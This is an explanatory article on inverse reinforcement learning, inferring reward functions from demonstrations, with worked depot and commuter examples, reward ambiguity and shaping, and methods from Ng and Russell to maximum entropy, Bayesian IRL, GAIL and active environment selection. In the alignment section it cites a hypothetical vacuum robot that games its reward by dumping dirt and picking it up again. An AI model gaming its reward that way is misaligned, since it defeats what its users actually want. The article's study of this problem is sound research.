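# Inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations, and what to do when good demonstrations cannot be given

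## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what it assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants, expressed as a reward function, from a record of what they do. A reward function is a rule that gives each state or action a number for how good it is for that person. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program already has the reward function and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Chess suits reinforcement learning well because it has a simple scoring rule, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts chess with cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can do these tasks, but nobody has a ready-made scoring rule for them, so IRL tries to infer one from how people do them.

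### States, actions and rewards

Most work on IRL describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

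Deciding when to replace a bus engine is a small example. The economist John Rust introduced the problem in 1987, and *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) still uses a version of it as a test problem. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, and replacing the engine costs a lot up front but brings them back down. In a simplified version, the state is the mileage, counted in steps from 1, and each month the manager either keeps the engine or replaces it. Keeping an engine at mileage m costs m and moves the bus to m + 1. Replacing it costs 5, and the bus starts the next month at 1. The rewards are the negatives of these costs, and γ is 0.9.

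A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, possibly with probabilities. "Replace at mileage 3" is a policy. The value of a policy π is the total discounted reward that it can be expected to bring from a given starting state:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

Starting from a new engine, replacing at mileage 3 has a value of about −25.3. Replacing at 2 comes to −28.9 and waiting until 4 to −25.8, so 3 is the best mileage at which to replace. In general the best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation,

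V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

which weighs what an action brings now against the value of the state it leads to. An optimal policy picks the maximising action everywhere.

### The same problem with the reward missing

In IRL the learner has all of this except r. Steinhardt and Evans, two researchers who wrote about the pitfalls of the method, use the usual notation MDP∖R, a decision process without its reward. In place of the reward the learner has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The task is to find a reward function that accounts for them. In Bayesian form,

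P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁|s₁,R) × P(a₂|s₂,R) × …

P(R) is the learner's prior belief about the reward. The remaining factors require a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their actions. The record does not contain this model, so two learners with different behavioural models can watch the same person and infer different rewards.

In the depot example, an observer who knows the maintenance costs but not the price of an engine sees the manager replace at mileage 3 every time. If the manager is acting optimally, the price must lie between 2.9 and 5.61. More observation will not narrow the range, because every price inside it leads to the same behaviour. The ambiguity is much worse when the reward function is unrestricted than when only one number is unknown. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits the behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal.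 *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists this difficulty among the field's central challenges. The fitting algorithms differ largely in how they choose among the candidate reward functions.

### Why not just copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning does not infer a reward. It trains a model on recorded state-action pairs to predict the action from the state, much as one might train a model to label photographs. Rawat and Rust note that this method need not assume the actions were good. IRL requires much more of the demonstrator, so it is worth using only if it offers some advantage over cloning.

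An inferred reward can still be used when conditions change. Suppose the depot's mechanics double their rates. A cloned policy goes on replacing engines at mileage 3. An observer who inferred a price between 2.9 and 5.61 can solve the new problem, and doesn't need the exact price, because every price in that range now leads to replacement at mileage 2. Arora and Doshi credit the general point to Stuart Russell: even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, may make a learned policy useless while the reward function still holds.

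Economists infer preferences largely for this reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data gave little evidence of what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the high tax and then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions depend on how accurate the inferred preferences are, but a model that only copied past purchases would have had little evidence about other tax rates. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. They report a 16 to 24 per cent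 improvement in route quality worldwide.

An inferred reward function might also let the learner do better than the demonstrator, if the learner knows how the demonstrator errs. A learner that assumes the demonstrations are optimal will look for a reward function that makes them optimal, so under unchanged conditions the best policy for that function is the demonstrated one or one that ties with it. Suppose the engine really costs 8, so that the best policy is to replace it at mileage 4, but the manager replaces it at 3 out of habit. An observer who assumes her behaviour is optimal infers a price of at most 5.61 and recommends replacing at 3. An observer who knows that she always acts one step early infers from the same record a price between 5.61 and about 9.05, and recommends replacing at 4.

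### Where the question came from

Engineers asked this question first, when Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law (in present terms, a policy) is optimal. A performance index plays the role of the reward function. Arora and Doshi describe inverse optimal control as learning the map from states to actions, but Kalman takes that map as given. He solved the problem only for systems with linear dynamics, a single control variable and quadratic losses. In these systems, a stable control law is optimal exactly when a quantity called the return difference has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency, which means that the feedback dampens the effect of variations in the components.

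A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the question to people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They asked by what criterion a human operator's performance might be optimal. They were partly motivated by dissatisfaction with ordinary engineering practice. Engineers were supposed to write down a performance index and derive the control law from it, but they actually tried one index after another until the result looked good. Obermayer and Muckler computed indices for published mathematical models of human operators and called their data inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea that operators optimise. They also recognised the problem of ambiguity, since any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under a suitable loss function. They therefore ruled out definitions of optimality that no control engineer would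 accept.

Economists came to the problem separately in the 1980s. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, cite work by Miller and Wolpin from 1984, Pakes from 1986 and Rust from 1987. The economists had to explain why a manager does not always make the same choice at the same mileage. They assumed that she sees something the observer does not, and modelled it as a random shock to each option's payoff. For one convenient distribution of shocks, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Machine learning researchers later derived the same formula from an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two models predict identical behaviour once their scales match, so nobody can tell them apart using only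 a record of states and actions.

That equivalence is convenient for computation but makes the manager's choices slightly awkward to interpret. In the economists' model, she never makes mistakes, and her choices vary because she acts on information that the observer lacks. But an observer can also interpret the same variation as mistakes. A learner that does so will "correct" decisions that were right given information it didn't have.

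The name and modern form of the problem come from computer science. Russell (1998) raised the question in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper at a conference on learning theory, partly to model the behaviour of humans and animals. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms, the last for the realistic case in which the learner has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. The approach is based on the idea that a reward function is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list that idea as a presupposition, which seems accurate.

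### The proposal to learn human goals this way

IRL attracted people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what humans want, because it is easy to make mistakes when specifying those goals by hand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Russell co-wrote in 2016, gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for the dirt it picks up and can earn more by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. The paper argues that a robot has to align its values with those of the people around it. It proposes a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the outset what that reward is. This differs from classical IRL, where the human simply acts well while the robot watches.

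Steinhardt and Evans name Russell as the most notable proponent of IRL as a way for machines to learn human values. They thought the approach promising, in part because evidence is plentiful, since any record of human behaviour is a potential source, from website clicks to history books. But much of this evidence is hard to use. A video of two pilots is not divided into states and actions, and if a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, somebody has to decide whether the blow reveals anything about what he values.

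In his 2015 essay "The easy goal inference problem is still hard" (republished in 2018 in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning), the alignment researcher Christiano set such practical troubles aside. He assumed the learner has unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

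Christiano argued that more data make a model of a person more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model reproduces the person "and no farther". To do better, a machine must identify which parts of human behaviour are mistakes and leave those out. It cannot learn this from predictive accuracy, because a model that predicts a blunder is equally accurate whether it treats the blunder as a mistake or as something the person wanted. The distinction therefore depends entirely on the model of human error, and the models in use were very simple, such as assuming that people tend to choose better actions, with some random noise. Christiano doubted that describing how people fall short of rationality would be any easier than describing human behaviour in full.

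IRL can still be useful despite this argument. Christiano himself calls it a powerful approach when the aim is to match an expert, and he accepts that a simple error model can be roughly right in a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another. His doubts are about tasks like designing a city or running a company. The argument also applies most strongly to a learner that has only behaviour to learn from, and in the approach he was criticising, the machine also asked its user clarifying questions.

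### A checklist

The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines the field's problem as extracting a reward function from the "(nearly) optimal behavior of an expert acting in an environment", which involves many assumptions.

1. The person can perform the task. Driving, the example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Abbeel and Ng, is ideal here: the trade-offs are hard to write down and a competent driver can simply show them. Someone with paralysed legs cannot show how they would like to walk in a powered exoskeleton.
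2. The person knows what they want and how the world will respond to their actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. A learner that credits the walker with full knowledge concludes that they wanted a walk.
3. The person acts optimally, or falls short in a way the learner knows about, as with the manager who replaces engines one step early.
4. The learner knows which options were open. If it wrongly believes that an action was available, it may conclude that the person had strong reasons to avoid it.
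5. The learner sees the features that matter to the person. Arora and Doshi discuss a car merging onto a motorway. A reward for matching the speed of the traffic captures part of a good merge and misses the distance to the cars in front and behind. A learner that measures only speed has no way to find the rest.

*IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal from the alignment discussion, adds a criticism related to the last two conditions. Typical algorithms assume a world with finitely many states, and their designers often don't specify how to turn raw observations into a list of the actions taken and the actions available.

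Some failures of these conditions are harder to notice than others. If a person cannot do the task, the recording is missing or visibly bad, and whoever is building the system will probably notice. If the café is closed, the recording looks clean and the learner gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Checking the learner's predictions may not expose the error either. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time, and could easily score better than a model that has the right goal but makes small errors about how the work leads to it.

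## Fitting a reward to demonstrations

Suppose every condition on that checklist holds. The depot manager knows what she wants and acts on it without error, and the observer sees every state and action. A great many reward functions still fit her record. The feasible reward set contains all reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour under the stated assumptions. Each fitting method is in effect a rule for choosing from this set.

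### Rewards that fit equally well

Any constant reward, including zero, makes every policy optimal. Rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so if all the depot's costs double, the best mileage for replacing an engine stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a less obvious source of ambiguity. They were studying reward shaping, in which a programmer adds bonuses for progress so that a program learns faster, and they asked which bonuses leave the best policy alone. Their answer uses a potential Φ, which can be any function that gives each state a number. Whenever the process moves from state s to state s′, the programmer adds

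F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

These additions cancel along any path, because each step adds a Φ(s′) that the next step subtracts with the same discount. Over an endless run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total reward changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The three also proved that any other change to the reward, except rescaling, may lead to worse policies without further assumptions about the environment.

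In the depot, where γ is 0.9, take the potential Φ(m) = −4m. The shaped rewards look nothing like the original ones:

| Mileage | Keep, true reward | Keep, shaped | Replace, true reward | Replace, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4.2 | −5 | −4.6 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.8 | −5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −3 | −5.4 | −5 | +3.4 |
| 4 | −4 | −6.0 | −5 | +7.4 |

Replacing at mileage 3 is still the best policy, even though the shaped columns suggest that the manager enjoys scrapping old engines, and enjoys it more the older they are. Starting from a new engine, the policy's value rises from about −25.3 to about −21.3, and every other policy's value rises by the same 4.

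The ambiguity is even wider with a single known environment. Varying the engine price between 2.9 and 5.61 does not change the manager's behaviour, and this variation is neither rescaling nor shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extended the 1999 result by describing all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

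### The widest margin

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy and that the reward depends only on the state. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, P_π for the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and P_a for the table that would apply if the person took action a everywhere. The values then satisfy V = R + γP_πV, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action does better in any state. Both sides of that comparison contain the reward of the current state, so it drops out and leaves

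(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

That inequality describes the feasible reward set of an optimal demonstrator. It is linear in R, so a linear programme, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, can search the set. But R = 0 satisfies the inequality, so the programme needs a criterion for selecting another solution. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell maximised the total gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one, with a cap on the size of any reward. They also subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours simple functions with a reward in only a few states.

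A small example shows how much of the answer comes from these preferences. Each minute, a person can choose to spend the next one in room A or room B, and always chooses B. The inequality reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A), which is all anyone can learn from the record. With a cap of 1 and no penalty, the programme returns R(B) = 1 and R(A) = −1, as if the person hated room A. In this example, any λ below 2 gives the same result, and any λ above 2 makes both rewards zero. The user has to set λ by hand, without guidance from the demonstrations.

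The inequality is probably a more lasting contribution than the programme, since it gives the feasible set exactly. The programme requires a complete policy, which people who record demonstrations rarely have. Ng and Russell's version for recorded trajectories represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and compares the demonstrator with policies that the algorithm generates as it runs. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call that version "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

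### Matching feature expectations

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng sought a policy that does as well as the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward function, whatever it is, and dropped the aim of recovering that function.

They could do this because they assumed a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists measured quantities such as speed or lane position and w holds the unknown weights. The feature expectations of a policy are the average discounted amounts of these quantities that it produces:

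μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

The value of the policy is then w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every choice of weights. If they differ slightly, the loss is small too. When the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's and the weights have length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

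where μ_E stands for the demonstrator's feature expectations. The learner never needs to know w.

The algorithm approaches μ_E in rounds.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

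Once it has collected its policies, the learner picks one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the mixture's feature expectations as close as possible to μ_E.

A driver has three equally long routes to work: one entirely on the motorway, one entirely on local roads, and one split evenly between the two. If the features are the fractions of the distance driven on the motorway and on local roads, the routes have features (1,0), (0,1) and (0.5,0.5). In ten trips the driver takes the motorway route 6 times, the local route once and the mixed route 3 times, so the average features are (0.75, 0.25). Suppose the algorithm starts from the local route. The driver's average has more motorway and less local road than this route, so the weights favour the motorway, and the best policy for those weights is the motorway route. Choosing the motorway route three-quarters of the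 time and the local route the rest of the time gives exactly (0.75, 0.25), so the algorithm stops. The resulting policy never uses the mixed route, which the driver took 3 times. If the algorithm had started from the mixed route, its final policy would have used the motorway and mixed routes equally often and never the local route.

All of these have the same value under any linear reward on these two features, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds. But the resulting prediction of which road the driver will take depends on an arbitrary starting point.

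The paper's best-known experiment used a simulated motorway on which the car drove at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the others. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from polite to hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and a person then chose a policy by inspection. The collision feature averaged 0 in the polite demonstration and 0.0001 in the learned driving, compared with 0.117 and 0.133 in the aggressive style. Other features matched more loosely. In the aggressive style, the human spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32 per cent. In the fifth style, the human kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, so one would expect collisions to have a weight of zero. The algorithm gave them a weight of +0.009, beside 0.81 for the middle lane. This weight is small,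 but because it is positive it rewards collisions, and Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

The theoretical guarantee also needs far more data than the experiment used. It holds with 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations, for k features and a probability δ of failure. With the simulator's 15 features, a tolerated loss ε of a tenth of the largest possible value and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this is about 19,000 trajectories. The experiment used one per style. The bound covers the worst case, so the experiment does not contradict it, but the theorem does not explain why two minutes were enough.

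If the true reward includes something that the features leave out, the learned policy can fall short of the demonstrator in proportion to what is missing. This shortfall can be large, as in the checklist's example of the merging car that measures only speed.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the requirement that the features match and added a rule for choosing among the behaviours that satisfy it. Of all the probability distributions over paths with the right average features, theirs is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability as evenly as the averages allow. It therefore expresses no preference between paths beyond what the features require. The distribution has a simple form. A path ζ with total features f_ζ has probability

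P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.72.

Fitting θ means choosing the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over the demonstrations, is the average feature values of the recorded paths minus the average feature values of paths under the model. If the driver uses more motorway than the model's paths do on average, gradient ascent raises the motorway weight. In an environment without randomness, the log-likelihood has a single peak, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

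For the commuter, fitting starts at θ = (0,0), where each route has probability 1/3 and the expected average features are (0.5, 0.5). The observed average is (0.75, 0.25), so the gradient is (0.25, −0.25) and the first step raises the motorway weight and lowers the local one. To find where the gradient is zero, let x = exp((θ₁−θ₂)/2). The probabilities of the motorway, local and mixed routes are then in the ratio x² : 1 : x. Setting the expected motorway share to 0.75 gives x² − x − 3 = 0, so x ≈ 2.30 and θ₁ − θ₂ ≈ 1.67. The fitted probabilities are about 0.62 for the motorway, 0.12 for the local roads and 0.27 for the mixed route.

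The observed frequencies were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The model reproduces only the averages, so if the driver likes the mixed route for its variety, two road-type features cannot represent that preference.

The fit also doesn't determine θ uniquely. Because the features of every route sum to 1, adding the same number to both weights raises every route's score by the same amount and doesn't change the probabilities. The weights (1.67, 0) and (−5, −6.67) therefore fit the ten trips equally well, although driving is mildly pleasant under the first pair and very unpleasant under the second. We can't tell from the ten trips which is true, because all the routes are the same length and the driver never had a chance to drive less.

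The figure of 1.67 also depends on an assumption about noise. A driver with preferences half as strong and half as much noise in their decisions would produce the same demonstrations. Maximum-entropy methods fix the scale by assuming a standard noise level, so the weights measure the strength of a preference relative to that noise.

The method can learn from inconsistent choices because it allows for randomness. The observer can infer roughly how much worse the driver finds local roads from the one trip that used them. If the observer had assumed that all ten trips were optimal, they would have concluded that the driver doesn't care about road type, because only equal weights make all three routes optimal.

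Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxis in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS records from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and split them into about 13,000 trips. They dropped roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, fitted the model to a fifth of the rest, and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states. Each path was described by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and end.

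| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90 per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Lowest cost, using the junction model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Assuming that taxi drivers take the fastest route already predicts 72 per cent of the distance, and the maximum-entropy model beats the next-best method by about one percentage point. Its gain in assigning probabilities was larger, as on average it gave the routes actually taken nearly three times the probability that the junction model gave them. The test trips came from the same city and the same drivers as the training trips, so they don't show whether the weights would predict routes as well elsewhere.

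The junction model did worse partly because of how it divides probability among paths. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths from A to B. The first junction offers either a direct path or a road that later splits in two. A model of noisy choice at each junction, scoring each turn by the best path beyond it, gives the direct path 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each. The percentages are different from B to A. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third in both directions.

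A city has too many paths to enumerate, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination. For each road segment, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of every route from there to the destination. It uses these sums to calculate the probability of each turn, then works forward from the starting point to calculate the expected number of visits to each segment.

Fitting a reward is harder when the environment involves chance. Ziebart and colleagues multiplied in the transition probabilities, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for driving on roads but poor for gambling, where the approximation treats a lucky outcome as the gambler's choice. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents the later version of the method, in which each choice depends only on what has happened so far.

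### A distribution over rewards

All the methods so far return one set of weights or one policy. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a typical record holds too little information for a single answer, and kept a probability for every reward function instead. They assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses better actions more often:

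P(a|s,R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s,a,R)).

Here Q*(s,a,R) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and α is the rationality parameter. If α is large, the demonstrator almost never picks an inferior action. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with the prior P(R) to give the posterior distribution.

The prior explicitly determines which of several equally good rewards is preferred. Someone who expects most states not to matter can use a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero. For a task with a goal, where a few states are valuable and many are worthless, a distribution with peaks at both ends is suitable. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. They also proved that when the demonstrator is optimal and the whole policy is available, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable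 reward function under a Laplace prior, so the penalty λ can be read as a statement of prior belief.

An agent with a posterior over reward functions can maximise expected value by planning for the posterior mean alone, because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the reward. Ramachandran and Amir estimated this mean by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps between neighbouring reward functions and accepts or rejects each step according to how the posterior probability changes. It keeps track of the current optimal policy and updates it only when a step makes it suboptimal, which saves a lot of computation.

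They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect demonstrators. One was a learning program stopped just before it found the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's method did, and the policies derived from it lost less value. The experiment is a fair test of tolerance to mild error, but the true rewards were drawn independently for each state, which suits a method that assumes independent rewards. Rewards in real tasks may not be independent.

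The main practical complaint has been how much computation the sampler needs. Computing optimal values from a reward function means solving the whole decision problem, and the sampler has to repeat some of that work many times. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead samples the values and computes the reward from them, which takes little computation. The method scales better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states, and according to the paper it is the first sampler of its type to handle continuous states.

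No amount of sampling removes the ambiguity, however. If the commuter's two weights have independent normal priors with the same spread, then after ten trips the posterior for θ₁ − θ₂ has narrowed, but the posterior for θ₁ + θ₂ is exactly the prior. It would still be the prior after ten thousand trips on the same three routes. The full posterior shows this, but a user who takes only the mean gets a single number for the sum, with no sign that it came from the prior.

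### Adversarial methods

The algorithms above need either a manageable list of states or a good list of features, and a robot with a camera has neither. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two neural networks against each other, a discriminator and the learner's policy. The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. The policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies its state-action pairs as the demonstrator's. Training ideally ends when the discriminator can do no better than chance.

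GAIL extends the idea of matching feature expectations by training a discriminator to find any feature on which the policy's behaviour still differs from the expert's. Nobody has to specify the features by hand, and GAIL can copy complicated movements from few demonstrations. But when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two behaviours, it gives the same output everywhere, which amounts to a constant reward. Training therefore produces a policy, but may not produce a reward that is useful in other settings.

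Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to keep a reward. They built the discriminator around g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward. They proved that g is correct up to a constant, assuming that the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable results and the states are suitably connected. The engine price in the depot depends on an action, so the proof would not cover it.

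### When the environment changes

How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that imitation does not require the inferred preferences to be the person's real ones, as long as they help produce the behaviour. They do need to be the real ones if the goal is to understand what the person wants. A reward that happens to produce the right behaviour in the original environment is also not enough for transfer to a new one, which is inverse reinforcement learning's main advantage over cloning.

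Suppose the depot switches to reconditioned engines, which start at mileage 2. Under the true costs, the best policy is now to replace at mileage 4, with a value of about −32.3 from a freshly fitted engine. An observer who had settled on the shaped rewards in the table would instead replace the engine every month. Each replacement costs only 0.6 under the shaped rewards but actually costs 5, so the policy's true value is −50.

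The shaped reward for replacing an engine included a term for arriving at mileage 1, which cancelled exactly as long as new engines started at 1. In the new depot they start at 2, so the term no longer cancels fully, and the remainder makes the reward for replacement far too high. More data from the old depot would not have helped, because every new engine there started at mileage 1.

There was no symptom before the switch. Arora and Doshi review several ways to score an inferred reward. They reject comparing it directly with the true reward, because rescaling a reward changes its numbers but not the behaviour it produces. Counting the states in which the learned policy and the demonstrator's policy agree can also mislead, since one wrong action at a crucial moment may ruin the task. They favour comparing how much value the two policies earn under the true reward. By this measure, the shaped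 reward has an error of zero in the old depot and 17.7 in the new one. Typically, as here, the behaviour matches in training and goes wrong only after a change. This test also requires the true reward, which researchers have in simulations but not for real people.

Demonstrations in more than one environment can reduce this ambiguity. Suppose the commuter's city opens a motorway shortcut half as long as the other routes, with features (0.5, 0). The weights (1.67, 0) predict that he will take it on 21 per cent of trips, and the weights (−5, −6.67) predict 88 per cent, though the two were indistinguishable before. Observing how often he takes this one new option is enough to fix the sum of the weights. For example, if he takes it exactly as often as the full motorway route, then θ₁ must be 0 and θ₂ must be −1.67.

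The same thing happens in larger problems. Take the causal version of the maximum-entropy model, which describes a person who collects reward plus a bonus for keeping each choice random. Even if the observer knew the exact probability of every action, the rewards consistent with them would be

r(s,a) = (1/α) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′),

where α is larger the smaller that bonus is, and V can be any function of the state. This is potential-based shaping again, and it leaves one free number per state. With two actions in each of N states there are 2N rewards to find, and one environment supplies N equations. A second environment supplies N more, which can be enough if its transitions are different enough that the new equations do not repeat the old ones. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity in this way.

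Because each demonstration takes an expert's time, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. The learner chooses from a fixed set of environments that share one reward function but differ in their transitions or starting points. After each demonstration, it updates its estimate of the reward weights and selects the environment where the next demonstration is expected to be most informative.

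To find the environment where the learner would learn most, the method measures how sharply the best behaviour in each environment would respond to a small change in the reward weights, in every direction. If the behaviour would not respond, for example because the change amounts to shaping or concerns states nobody can reach, demonstrations in that environment carry no information about that direction. The learner adds up the information it has collected in each direction and picks the environment that is informative about the directions where its total is lowest. Because this calculation relies on a rough estimate of the weights, the method starts with a warm-up that cycles through all the environments.

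After the warm-up, the suboptimality gap in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent directions the reward has, and no longer on the number of available environments. If behaviour in an environment outside the set depends on a direction that can't be learned from any of the available ones, there is an additional error that more demonstrations can't remove. For example, nobody could have predicted the commuter's use of the shortcut from watching him on equal-length routes, however often they watched.

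The experiments used random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and Villin and colleagues then measured the worst suboptimality gap over 1,000 environments that it had not seen. These are the results for training sets of ten environments that differed from one another to very uneven degrees, with the gap multiplied by 100:

| Method | Worst gap in unseen environments |
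|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 13.6 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 19.6 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 20.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 24.4 |
| GAIL, one environment | 96.1 |

The lower rows raise doubts about the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning, which is that a reward can in principle carry over to new conditions where a policy cannot. With demonstrations from only one environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than copying the actions. It also did worse when the training environments differed more evenly, with a gap of 18.2 against 15.1 for cloning. A reward inferred from a single environment may not capture what should carry over. GAIL's result is consistent with the concern about what remains of its discriminator after training.

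The version without a warm-up did best, which is a little odd because the theory covers only the version with one. Villin and colleagues concede that their warm-up is too cautious and suggest that active selection may naturally start with the environments that cover new directions.

In a second experiment, the learner chose which of 100 small mazes to see demonstrated, without knowing how much each of three goals was worth. Without a warm-up, the learner did as well with 20 demonstrations of mazes it chose as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The learner often chose mazes that had no solution. Because walls blocked every goal in these mazes, the simulated expert wandered evenly over the open squares, and the learner could infer that all ordinary squares were worth the same.

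The inference is valid because the simulated expert followed the learner's behavioural model exactly, including its known level of randomness. A person shut in a maze with no way to the goal would probably not wander evenly. They might search for a hidden door, or sit down and wait, and a learner that expected random wandering would then infer that the squares they preferred were rewarding. The paper extends the method to experts who depart from the model, with an additional error proportional to their suboptimality. The method is limited to small problems with linear rewards, and it assumes that changing the environment is easier than getting more of the expert's time, which is true of a driving simulator but not of the streets of Pittsburgh.

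## Testing the assumption that the demonstrator acts well

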